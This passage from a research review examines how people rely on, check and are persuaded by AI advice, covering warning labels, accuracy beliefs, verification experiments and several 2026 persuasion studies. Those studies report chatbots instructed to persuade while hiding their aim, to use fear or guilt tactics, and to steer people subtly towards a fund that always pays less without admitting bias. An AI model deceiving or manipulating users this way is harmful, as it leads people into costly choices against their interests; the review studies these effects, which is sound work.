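The instruction had almost no effect. If anything, the sceptical group improved slightly less with the AI's help, because they benefited less from right advice and were hardly better protected from wrong advice. Peters and Scharlau ran each task in a laboratory and online, and the instruction seemed to help in only one of the four versions. They suggest that the disclaimers on today's chatbots may be equally ineffective, though they also cite an experiment in which a disclaimer that stayed on the screen reduced overreliance.

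A warning about AI errors may help people more after they stop using the AI than while they are using it. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted samples by the colour of their cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong recommendations for one kind of sample. Participants with the AI misclassified 32% of those samples if they had received a warning about errors and 35% if they hadn't. Participants without the AI misclassified 4%. In a later phase without the AI, the error rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for those who had never had the AI. Many participants seem to have followed the AI's recommendations without adopting its rule as their own, and the warning may have made them less likely to adopt it.

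### Beliefs about accuracy on the task in hand

Stated beliefs predicted behaviour much better in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* by Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026). The 240 participants made 7,200 decisions about whether to accept a simulated AI's output or act independently. The tasks were correcting grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images, and the AI's accuracy was fixed within each task. People's beliefs about that accuracy were the main predictor of whether they delegated to the AI.

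This fits the other results if people decide whether to rely on AI by comparing its accuracy with their own. A translator may trust AI a great deal in general but translate a contract herself because she thinks AI would get 70% of the sentences right and she would get 95%. A tourist who distrusts AI may also think it would get 70% right, but copy its translation because he could translate fewer than one sentence in ten. A survey of general trust would predict both choices wrongly, while one that asked about the AI's accuracy and their own would predict them correctly. The psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein argued similarly decades ago that an attitude predicts an action best when researchers measure both at the same level of detail.

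By this reasoning, self-confidence should matter too, but Biswas and colleagues are inconsistent about whether it did. They report in their abstract that more confident people relied on the AI less, even when they held the same beliefs about its accuracy, but in their introduction that confidence did not predict delegation once they took those beliefs into account.

People with more general trust in automation started with higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. Seeing the AI succeed and fail then gave them better evidence of its accuracy, which may be why general trust was such a weak predictor in the nurses' study, where participants received feedback after every case.

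People also carried their beliefs from one task to the next. When someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of a task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. So a person who finishes the grammar task believing that the AI is 90% accurate will start planning a trip with an estimate 6 to 8 points higher than someone who finishes at 70%. Yet skill at grammar is weak evidence of skill at planning trips. Similarly, someone who has a chatbot fix the spelling in a letter to an airline may then trust it more than they should about the airline's refund rules.

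People can act on what they believe about an AI and still make the wrong decision, because the belief is wrong. Biswas and colleagues found that people revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. Suppose someone estimates that an AI is right 80% of the time, and gives that estimate as much weight as ten cases they have seen themselves, eight right and two wrong. The AI then gets five of the next ten cases right. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the new estimate should be 13 out of 20, or 65%. A person who moves only half as far ends at 72.5%. If they would get 70% right alone, they will keep delegating to the AI when they should stop. A questionnaire about their belief would predict that decision correctly, since they are acting on what they believe.

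Skitka's flight experiment also found a link between opinion and behaviour, in the same direction, but neither study shows that the beliefs caused the behaviour. The researchers controlled the AI's accuracy but not people's opinions of it, and someone who has just estimated that the AI is 80% accurate may feel obliged to act accordingly. To test for causation, researchers could tell randomly assigned groups different things about the same AI's record and observe how often each group followed the same wrong answers.

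### Who checks an answer?

People's general attitudes to AI seem to matter more for whether they check its answers than for whether they accept them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each page displayed a chatbot's answer, which was right for three questions and wrong for three. Participants could look for the answer anywhere else, and a browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited. Earlier researchers had often only asked people whether they had used other sources, which Yazan and colleagues consider unreliable.

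Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on their existing views, including their trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer, and others checked none. Both habits work poorly when half of the answers are wrong. The first group spent time confirming right answers, and the second caught none of the wrong ones.

People may have fallen back on habit because they had little other information. The right answer to the forest question was Suriname, and the chatbot's wrong answer was neighbouring French Guiana. Someone who doesn't know the answer has no reason to doubt one more than the other. General trust matters most when people know nothing more specific, as it did at the start of Biswas and colleagues' experiment. When people had more information, as in Møller and colleagues' experiment with news videos, they were somewhat more selective about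 what they checked.

The payment may also have encouraged participants to act out of habit. They received 10 pence for each question they answered, so checking took time without earning anything extra. With more at stake, some who never checked might have done so.

People who checked answers with another AI tended to get more questions right, but people who checked with an ordinary web search did not. This doesn't show that asking a second chatbot is the better method, because people chose how to check, and those who thought of asking another AI may have been better at finding answers anyway. The researchers had also planted the first chatbot's errors, so there was no particular reason for a second chatbot to repeat them. When AI systems make the same mistake on their own, as they sometimes did in the quiz tournament, a second opinion can make a wrong answer look more reliable.

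Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often if their chatbot had a warm, friendly style than if it had a neutral one. Yazan and colleagues believe that people were unaware of this influence, in which case a questionnaire is unlikely to reveal it.

### What changes when people check

*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment at Penn State by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Depending on the group, the screen had a small warning icon, a button that people had to press to check the answer, an optional button to check it, or none of these.

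Nearly half of the people offered an optional check used it. Trust in the assistant fell among those who clicked the check's icon, but not among those who only saw it. People who checked were also less likely to accept false claims as accurate. A more conversational assistant made the false information seem more credible.

People who doubt an answer are more likely to check it, so those who clicked the optional button may have been more sceptical from the start. The difference between them and the people who didn't click therefore shouldn't all be credited to the button. The compulsory button is a better test, because everyone in that group had to press it, whatever they thought of the answer. McVerry doesn't separate the results for the two buttons, so it is unclear how much of the fall in trust came from the checking.

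The result still suggests why warnings often have less effect than hoped. The icon warned only that the answer might be wrong, which is true of every answer. The button showed whether evidence supported that particular answer, which gave people a specific belief to act on. But more than half of the people who could choose whether to check did not, even though it took one click, they knew they were testing a new product, and some of the claims were absurd. The experiment also asked people only to rate credibility, not to choose between treatments. Someone who rates a claim as less credible may still act on it, as the passenger who half doubted the 90-day rule did.

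### When an organisation stands behind the chatbot

That passenger doubted the chatbot but didn't check its answer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), argues that researchers should measure doubting and checking separately. It covers chatbots that people reasonably assume give information on an organisation's behalf, like Air Canada's. The review defines scepticism as recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, and verification as comparing the answer with another source. It treats both as separate from reliance. It also distinguishes trying to check an answer from succeeding, because people can look at a second source and still miss the error.

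People who rely on the same false answer may need different kinds of help. A warning might have helped Moffatt, who seems not to have doubted the chatbot. The passenger who wanted to avoid a telephone queue needed a quicker way to check. Someone who opened the linked page but skimmed past the sentence that rules out claims made after travel would need a clearer page.

Few experiments can distinguish between people's scepticism about AI, their checking of it and their reliance on it. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies of people using AI to complete tasks. By their classification, all 18 examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when an intervention reduces reliance, researchers often have to assume that it made people more doubtful or more careful.

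The review also describes an intervention that made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims. In another experiment, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a system tends to fail seems more promising, and it improved their ability to detect errors in three kinds of task. Linked sources also seem to help because they make checking easier, whereas explanations without sources can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

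We know much less about whether a company's name makes people check less. Most of the 18 studies used general search tools or laboratory tasks, and Blanchard and colleagues found little direct evidence from organisations' own chatbots. A customer might reasonably trust an airline more than a general chatbot about the airline's own fares. Experiments that ask people to judge a chatbot's answers may also make them more alert than real customers, who are thinking about their flight. A better test would give randomly chosen customers the same false answer, with or without the company's name, and record who opened the policy page before buying.

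### Which questions to ask, and when

The most useful questions to ask before the task are about accuracy, such as "Of the next 20 answers, how many will the AI get right?" and "How many would you get right without it?" The difference between the two estimates should predict how often someone follows the AI, and researchers can compare both estimates with the true figures. Researchers could also ask whether people intend to use the advice, since intentions predicted behaviour better than preferences did in the investment game and better than general trust did in the nurses' study. A question about general trust can help predict who will check, but researchers shouldn't expect it to predict which wrong answers people will accept.

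After each answer, and before giving any feedback, researchers should ask about that answer specifically: "How likely is it that this is correct?" They can then compare the ratings each person gave to the wrong answers they accepted and to those they rejected, a comparison missing from the nurses' study. If people accept answers they rate as 30% likely to be right, even though they think their own answer is better, they are knowingly acting against their beliefs. If they rate the wrong answers they accept at 90%, they have failed to notice the errors.

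Asking people to estimate the chance that an AI answer is wrong may prompt them to look for errors, which would make them more careful than they are at home. Asking after the decision avoids this but lets people adjust their rating to justify what they have done. Researchers could randomise whether the question comes before or after the decision, ask about only some of the answers, and include a group that gets no questions. If that group follows wrong advice more often, the questions have changed behaviour.

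Questions asked at the end of a study are the least useful for predicting behaviour because people may answer with hindsight, as some students may have done in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. Satisfaction is a particularly poor guide. Blanchard and colleagues describe a shopping experiment in which people were more satisfied with an AI search tool even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

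Researchers can still reasonably ask people at the end which errors they noticed and why they ignored them, because a record of clicks can't show this. But the record is a better measure of whether people checked, since they can misremember, like the pilots who remembered cues that had never appeared. *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction* suggests also measuring visual attention, because neither ratings nor decisions fully show whether people notice errors. In its experiments, though, attention also depended on how hard the images were to classify, so a change in attention is not by itself a sign of distrust.

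## When AI persuades people, do changes in belief predict changes in behaviour?

People's estimates of an AI's accuracy predict fairly well whether they will follow its advice. Persuasion researchers usually measure stated belief change instead, by asking people how strongly they agree with a cause before and after an AI argues for it. If that change predicted what people did next, researchers could estimate an AI's influence on behaviour with two survey questions. Several large experiments published in 2026 tested whether it does by recording signatures, donations and investments as well as opinions.

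### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults. AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions from organisations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, the Woodland Trust and Save the Children.

Each participant rated their support for one petition and its sponsor on seven-point scales, then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The researchers had instructed the AI to get the person to sign the petition without revealing that aim, except in a control group of about a fifth of participants, where the AI talked about a neutral subject such as recycling or antibiotics. Everyone then rated their support again.

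Next, the researchers asked participants whether they wished to sign. Those who said yes could sign by opening a separate website, entering their name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organisation and clicking a button. They could stop at any point, and only those who completed every step counted as having signed. Signing took little effort, but it committed people to more than a survey answer does.

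The persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second, compared with the control group. Better tactics don't fully explain the difference, because the effect of one prompt used in both experiments, which told the model to present facts about the issue, rose from about 12 points to 16. The second experiment also had newer models, new participants and some different petitions.

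The first experiment measured three other behaviours:

- Participants could give the sponsor part of their own bonus, which was between 50p and £4. Those who had the persuasive conversation gave 8p more on average, or 4.9 percentage points more of the bonus.
- They could click a screen up to 100 times, raising 3p for the sponsor with each click. They made 2.3 more clicks, worth about 7p, but the effect was no longer significant without the petition on child poverty.
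- They could switch the donation to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. They were 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the petition's sponsor.

The effects looked modest where people had to give up money or effort. But the models' task was to collect signatures, so these results don't show how much money they could have raised if that had been the task.

### A correlation near zero

The first experiment had 15 persuasive conditions, combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. The second had eight, one for each persuasion strategy. For each condition, Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much the conversation raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. If one effect predicted the other, the conditions that raised support most should also have raised signing most. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in the first experiment and 0.18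 in the second, and neither differed significantly from zero.

With so few conditions, a correlation is very imprecise. The table gives approximate 95% ranges, calculated from the published correlations and the number of conditions. The last column converts them into the chance that, of two conditions picked at random, the one with the larger effect on attitudes also has the larger effect on signing. This conversion assumes that the effects roughly follow a bell curve.

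| Experiment | Correlation | Approximate 95% range | Same condition ahead on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (15 conditions) | 0.05 | −0.47 to 0.55 | 52% of the time (34% to 69%) |
| Second (8 conditions) | 0.18 | −0.60 to 0.79 | 56% of the time (30% to 79%) |

The results are compatible with attitudes being a useful guide to behaviour, no better than a coin toss, or misleading. Pooling the experiments gives a correlation of about 0.09, with a range from −0.37 to 0.51, so a very close relationship looks unlikely but a moderate one remains possible. This estimate is rough because the experiments' conditions differed in different ways.

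The strategies in the second experiment also differed too little in their effect on signing for a correlation to be easy to detect. The weakest raised signing by 16.2 points and the strongest by 23.7. A statistical test for differences among them gave a value of 22.4, compared with an average of 7 expected by chance, so nearly a third of the variation in these effects was probably noise. Their effects on support for the petition varied much more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations.

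These correlations compare conditions, so they don't show whether individuals whose attitudes change are more likely to act. Suppose that, under every set of instructions, people whose support rose were twice as likely to sign as people whose support didn't. Attitude change would then predict signing for individuals, but the correlation across conditions could still be zero if one set of instructions changed more minds while another got more existing supporters to finish the form. Comparing conditions is useful to a researcher choosing between two prompts, but not to someone who wants to know whether a friend will act on a new opinion.

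### Earlier evidence on messages

Research on persuasive messages from before today's chatbots suggests a closer link between belief and behaviour. O'Keefe (2021), in *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, reviewed 317 studies of 22 message variations, or different ways of making a case. Which version worked better, and by how much, was "strikingly similar" whether the studies measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. Intentions predicted behaviour especially well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this review among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour don't always correspond, but its main conclusion is that the effects are similar.

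O'Keefe drew on far more studies, which is a good reason not to treat two correlations from 23 conditions as conclusive. But a chatbot that answers objections for seven minutes may work differently from a fixed message. And if most message variations had little effect on any outcome, their effects would look similar across outcomes for that reason alone.

Tappin and Hewitt, two of the petition researchers, had already looked at this question in *Using survey experiment pretesting to support future pandemic response* (2024). They considered whether health campaigns should test their messages in a survey before paying to spread them, which depends on whether the messages that do best in the survey also do best in the real campaign. Their best guess for the correlation between survey and campaign performance was 0.50, with a pessimistic value of 0.20 and an optimistic value of 0.80, and they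 called the evidence severely limited. The range for each petition experiment includes 0.50. Someone who started with their estimate should probably lower it after seeing the petition results, but has no strong reason to lower it to zero.

The wording of the attitude question may also have weakened the link. People rated how much they supported a petition, but a question about whether they intended to sign it would have been closer to the behaviour. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Dablander et al*, used the argument that intentions are closer to action to defend a climate study that had measured intentions, after critics objected that only measures of behaviour were adequate. They cite meta-analyses in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.43 to 0.51, and in which interventions with larger effects on intentions also had larger effects on behaviour. They accept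 that the link may be weaker for difficult or risky actions, such as civil disobedience.

Measures of intention can exaggerate the effects of interventions on behaviour, even when they rank those interventions correctly. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a study of flu vaccination in Hong Kong, cites a review of 47 experiments in which medium-to-large changes in intention led to only small-to-medium changes in behaviour. Researchers could measure this gap directly with the petition procedure, by comparing how many people said they wished to sign with how many finished the form.

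### Facts that changed attitudes but not signatures

Some of the petition results are stronger evidence than the correlations because they compare large groups. In the first experiment, conversations in which the model was told to present facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations. Conversations that used other persuasive instructions, drawn at random from a set of 200, raised it by 0.07. Yet the fact-based conversations raised petition signing by about 12 percentage points, and the others raised it by about 13.

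Each of these groups had roughly 2,100 people. Allowing for chance, the effect of the facts on signing could have been anywhere from 4 points lower to 2 points higher than that of the other instructions. If changing attitudes were the main way to win signatures, an almost threefold advantage in attitude change should have led to a clearer advantage in signing.

In the second experiment, the same factual strategy was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign, at 16.2 points. Among the other strategies, helping people plan when and how they would sign scored 21.2 points, and leading them step by step from a shared value to an explicit pledge scored 20.6. The most successful strategy, at 23.7 points, let the model choose among all the methods as the conversation went on.

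Attitudes may still affect signing. Presenting facts could have won some signatures by changing attitudes but lost others by taking up time the model could have spent asking for a signature or helping someone plan. To separate these effects, researchers could end every conversation with the same request and vary only what comes before it.

Hackenburg and colleagues also asked people how much they had learned. Across the conditions, reported learning correlated strongly with attitude change (0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second) but not with extra signing (−0.15 and −0.16). In the first experiment, the approximate ranges for these correlations don't overlap (0.65 to 0.96 for attitudes and −0.62 to 0.39 for signing), so learning was almost certainly more closely related to attitudes than to signing. The strong correlations also show that 15 or even eight conditions were enough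 to detect a very strong relationship, but the design could still have missed a moderate link between attitudes and signing.

Part of the correlation between learning and attitudes may come from how the researchers measured them. People rated both after the same conversation, and those who had enjoyed it may have given higher ratings on both. Enjoyment is less likely to affect whether someone fills in a form on another website, though some participants may still have signed because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

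Hackenburg and colleagues planned the analyses of correlation and information in advance only for the second experiment, which had eight conditions. These analyses were exploratory in the first experiment, so the agreement between the two experiments matters more than either result alone.

### Persuasion and mobilisation

Political scientists distinguish persuasion, which changes what people think, from mobilisation, which gets people to act on what they already think. In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mainly among people who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

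An invented example shows how this could produce a correlation near zero. Of 100 people, 50 already support a petition and 50 don't. After a neutral conversation, 15 supporters and 2 non-supporters sign. After a persuasive one, 30 supporters and 4 non-supporters sign, and average support among the non-supporters rises from 3.0 to 3.6 out of 7. Signing and average support both rise, but 15 of the 17 extra signatures come from supporters, whose opinions barely changed. A second chatbot that was better at persuading non-supporters but worse at getting supporters to sign would change attitudes more and collect fewer signatures.

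Someone who already rates a petition 7 out of 7 can't rate it higher, which could make supporters look harder to persuade than they are. Hackenburg and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it didn't explain the pattern. But the comparison of supporters and non-supporters was exploratory, and an audience with more undecided people might behave differently.

Mobilisation is easy to miss in a study that measures only beliefs. If someone already suspects that a vaccine is dangerous, a chatbot might prompt them to cancel their appointment without changing that belief. Questionnaires before and after the conversation would record the same false belief, and the chatbot would appear to have had no effect. The petition experiments didn't test cases like this, in which the existing belief is false and acting on it could be harmful.

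### Policies, funds and supplements

Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model on a wider range of decisions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or rated their preference between two food supplements. They then chatted with the model, which argued for one side, and answered again on the same 0 to 100 scale.

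Participants then received two requests. The first was for a commitment in principle, either to sign a petition anonymously or to ask to talk to a financial or health adviser. The second was for money. They could give part of their bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra bonus on their investment plan, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, but participants believed their money was at stake.

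Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to a model that had the same goal but was told not to deceive and was not told to manipulate. The control group turned over cards with written arguments, which also favoured one side. The study therefore compared the chatbot's influence with that of one-sided reading, whereas the petition experiments compared persuasion with no persuasion.

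Akbulut and colleagues report the differences as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. Among people who initially disagreed with the assigned side of a policy, 31% changed sides after reading the cards, so the odds were 31 to 69, or about 0.46. With the manipulative model, 49% changed sides, so the odds were about 0.97. The odds ratio is 0.97 divided by 0.46, or about 2.1. The table compares the cards with the manipulative model and gives the published odds ratios in brackets.

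| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides | 31% → 49% (2.10) | 35% → 65% (3.44) | 46% → 55% (1.42) |
| Became much surer of first view | 47% → 56% (1.46) | 17% → 49% (4.76) | 58% → 59% (1.04) |
| Committed in principle | 34% → 40% (1.34) | 17% → 20% (1.20) | 20% → 21% (1.07) |
| Committed money | 12% → 15% (1.25) | 52% → 62% (1.52) | 10% → 11% (1.16) |

In finance, both measures of belief changed significantly and more people staked money, though requests for an adviser didn't rise significantly. In public policy, beliefs and petition signing changed significantly, but donations didn't. In health, more people changed sides after talking to the manipulative model, but neither action changed significantly.

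The health result is only weak evidence that beliefs changed without behaviour changing. The odds ratio for paying for a trial had a 95% range of 0.87 to 1.53, which includes the odds ratio of 1.42 for changing sides. A rough comparison suggests that the difference between the two could easily be chance. Similarly, in *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions*, ads had significant effects on beliefs and attitudes but not on intentions, yet a direct comparison found no significant difference among the three effects (p = 0.18).

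The change in health beliefs was also limited. The manipulative model didn't make people surer of a view they already held. The other model made significantly fewer people surer of their first view than the cards did. It also got slightly fewer people to change sides, but that difference wasn't significant. So there was less belief change to carry over into behaviour than in the other two areas.

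Participants in India were more likely than those in the UK and the US to make commitments about policy and health, although fewer of them became much surer of their initial views. But these comparisons combine the chatbot and card groups, so they may reflect a greater general willingness to say yes rather than a greater effect of the AI.

### When the action changes with the belief

A further complication in the DeepMind study is that Akbulut and colleagues always matched the petition to the participant's final opinion. Participants saw a petition supporting the policy if they ended up in favour of it, or one opposing it if they ended up against it.

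Suppose that 100 people support facial recognition by the police, and 40% of people will sign any petition they agree with. If nobody changes their mind, 40 sign in favour. If a chatbot turns 50 of the 100 against the policy, 20 sign in favour and 20 against. The signing rate is still 40%, so counting signatures without regard to side would show no effect on behaviour, even though support fell by half and 20 people signed against the policy.

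The financial and health actions also followed people's final choices. People could pay for a trial of whichever supplement they ended up preferring, whether the model had talked them into the second or they had stayed with the first. A rise in purchases would show that people had become readier to act on their preferences, but switching supplements would not by itself be expected to cause one. So the lack of a significant rise in health commitments isn't good evidence that people failed to act on their new beliefs.

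The definition of the petition measure adds some doubt. Akbulut and colleagues list it as signing a petition that agreed with the model's goal. If they counted only those signatures, every person who changed sides would become a potential signatory, so the count could rise even if people were no readier to act. That increase would still be a real change in behaviour, but the petition wouldn't be an independent check on the ratings, because who saw it depended on them.

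The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by offering the same petition to everyone assigned to an issue, whatever their final opinion. Opponents could refuse to sign, and any who were persuaded and signed added to the effect.

The DeepMind finance result shows that talking to the model made people more willing to risk money on their plan, but it doesn't show that this left them worse off. A participant who staked the extra £1 believed it could double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, staking would be worth about £1.17 on average, so it could be a sensible choice. To show harm, researchers could steer people towards a fund that does worse than another in every outcome.

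### Chatbots against professional fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders, first on attitudes and then on donations. In one experiment, AI models changed people's attitudes towards policies by 5.9 points more, on a scale of 0 to 100, than professional canvassers did in text conversations.

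The donation experiment had 2,888 participants. Some talked to Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6, some to one of 18 canvassers, and some to an AI about a neutral subject. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants didn't know in advance whether their partner was human. Afterwards, they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

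The canvassers raised donations by 6.6p compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3p. The share of people who gave something was 6 percentage points higher after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who gave donated 12.9p more.

The AI beat professional canvassers at changing both attitudes and behaviour, so the two measures agreed in this comparison. That gives some support for using attitude studies to judge whether AI is more influential than people. But it is a single comparison, and the two experiments had different subjects and instructions. The donation experiment also used only one AI prompt, so we can't tell whether the prompt that changes attitudes most would raise the most money.

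That prompt told the model to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. The facts that did little for signing in the petition experiments were about the issue itself. A description of rising child poverty may convince someone that the problem is serious, while a description of what £1 can buy gives them a reason to donate it. Without a comparison prompt, we can't tell how much of the AI's success came from this instruction.

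The canvassers also worked in an unfamiliar setting. They typed to strangers, couldn't paste in prepared text and couldn't use their voice or face. The result applies to written conversation and small sums, not to doorstep fundraising.

The effects on donations and attitudes both faded. In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and another chance to donate. They could no longer detect any effect of either the AI or the canvassers. In the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. A study that measured only immediate donations or opinions would have missed this decline. A short-lived effect may still be enough to secure a single payment or signature.

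### Steering with true and false claims

All of these experiments tested whether AI can steer people, not whether people act on its falsehoods. Someone who signs a petition to protect trees after talking to a chatbot hasn't necessarily made a mistake, so a rise in signatures isn't evidence of overreliance.

The DeepMind study suggests that a model can steer people without much manipulation. The model told not to deceive had nearly as much influence on policy and finance as the manipulative one. The odds ratio for changing sides on a policy was 1.83, compared with 2.10 for the manipulative model, and for staking money it was 1.38, compared with 1.52. Neither difference was significant. In the policy conversations, 8.8% of the first model's replies contained manipulative tactics, compared with 30.3% of the second's, and none of the tactics correlated significantly with behaviour. However, telling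 a model not to deceive doesn't guarantee that all its claims were true.

In the comparison with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the factual claims made in the attitude experiments. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims also had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This suggests false claims could change attitudes about as well as true ones. But the researchers didn't randomly assign false claims to conversations. They also measured attitudes, and the petition experiments give us reason not to equate those with behaviour.

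The link between belief and action may be closer for a factual error than for a political cause. Someone who believes a wrong quiz answer only has to write it down. A traveller who wrongly believes that refund claims stay open for 90 days has a specific reason to wait. Supporting electoral reform gives a person much less direction about what to do today, so whether they act can depend more on a prompt or reminder.

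Researchers could test this by having a chatbot make the same case to two randomly chosen groups, except that one decisive claim would be true in one version and false in the other. They would then ask everyone whether they believed the claim and give them the same opportunity to act on it. They could also include people who already believed the false version, to count separately the people the chatbot misled and those it only prompted to act on an existing belief.

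## Which experiments can show that a misleading model left someone worse off?

A rise in signatures or donations can't show that a misleading model left anyone worse off. For that, an experiment needs:

- Random assignment of the misleading output. People who ask a chatbot about investments may know less about them than people who don't, and might have made more mistakes anyway.
- A no-advice control. Without one, as in the mammogram experiment, the damage done by bad advice is mixed up with the benefit of good advice.
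- An action with a cost. People may accept a wrong answer carelessly when nothing depends on it.
- A standard of "worse" that doesn't depend on taste. If a chatbot talks someone out of a crime novel and into a romance, nobody else can say whether they lost by it.

The standard is usually the hardest part, because most products differ in several ways and buyers disagree about which of them matter.

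### Two funds, one of them always worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, solved this problem by offering 2,300 people a choice between two invented funds that tracked the same invented index. Because of the fees, one fund paid more than the other however the index moved. Choosing the lower-paying fund, a dominated option, was therefore a mistake for cautious and adventurous investors alike.

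Each fund takes a fixed fee from every purchase and a percentage of the final value. Write x for the amount a person spends on each purchase, β for the fixed fee and α for the percentage. After the fixed fee, x − β goes into the index. If the index multiplies this by G, the investor ends up with:

payoff = (x − β)(1 − α)G

With several purchases, each one grows by its own factor, and G is the sum of those factors. Both funds track the same index, so G is the same for both, and which fund pays more depends only on (x − β)(1 − α).

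Suppose fund A charges 1 per purchase and 10% at the end, while fund B charges 2 and 5%. If the index doesn't move, someone who invests 10 gets 9 × 0.9 = 8.10 from A and 8 × 0.95 = 7.60 from B. If the index doubles, they get 16.20 or 15.20, and if it halves, 4.05 or 3.80. A is better every time. For someone who invests 40, B is better, paying 36.10 against 35.10 if the index doesn't move. The two funds pay the same when:

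0.9(x − 1) = 0.95(x − 2)

The solution is x = 20. Below 20, A always pays more, because a fixed fee takes a larger share of a small sum. Above 20, B always pays more. In general, if A has the higher percentage and the lower fixed fee, the threshold is:

x = [βB(1 − αB) − βA(1 − αA)] ÷ (αA − αB)

In the experiment, participants received 100 units of play money in each of six periods, and 400 units were worth £1. They first decided how many units, from 15 to 100, to put into a fund every period. The rest earned no interest. They saw the exact fees only after this decision. Fund A charged 2 units and 9%, and fund B charged 6 units and 3%. The threshold above which fund B was better was therefore (6 × 0.97 − 2 × 0.91) ÷ 0.06, or about 66.7 units. Each person's amount was fixed before they received any advice, so the researchers knew which fund was better for them.

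The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The researchers randomly chose which fund it would promote and told it to steer people subtly, reply in no more than three short sentences and never admit to favouring one fund. When they gave the same model neutral instructions, it identified the better fund for 99% of the amounts they tried. Its bad advice therefore came mainly from its instructions, so the experiment tests steering rather than ordinary chatbot mistakes such as poor arithmetic.

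### How many people the chatbot misled

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The chatbot raised this share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. It had these effects even though people most often sent it only one message. The table gives the share who chose the better fund with each kind of adviser.

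| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid to persuade | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser, paid to persuade | 82.2% | 38.4% |

If bad advice never pushed anyone towards the better fund, then 46% of the people who would have chosen correctly chose wrongly because of the neutral chatbot. Nobody chose a fund before getting the advice, so this figure is the group-level equivalent of a harmful switch rate.

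Many of the people who chose correctly alone had probably not worked out the answer. Among those who invested more than the threshold, for whom B was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice. Among those who invested less, only 28.1% did, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. About four in five people in the no-advice group must have picked B, probably because 3% looks cheaper than 9%. But a person who picks the better fund for a poor reason still gets the money, so a chatbot that changes their mind still leaves them worse off.

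In the study by Greubel and colleagues, the larger investors seem to have been about as easy to mislead as the rest, though they were somewhat more financially literate. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, both groups lost about 45% of the right choices they would otherwise have made. The larger investors, who did well alone, chose correctly only 48.4% of the time with this chatbot. The others' rate fell by much less, from 28.1% to 15.8%, but they had made fewer right choices to begin with. Greubel and colleagues draw attention to the larger investors' result and question whether financial literacy is enough to protect people from biased advice.

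Greubel and colleagues randomised which fund the chatbot promoted, but they ran the groups with different kinds of adviser on different days, which weakens the comparison with the no-advice group. People in that group were older on average than those who got the neutral chatbot (33.7 against 30.2), and more of them came from Africa (38% against 30%). Adjusting for such differences changed the effects only slightly, to +21.6 and −30.2 points. The 53-point gap between good and bad chatbot advice doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers assigned people to one or the other at random.

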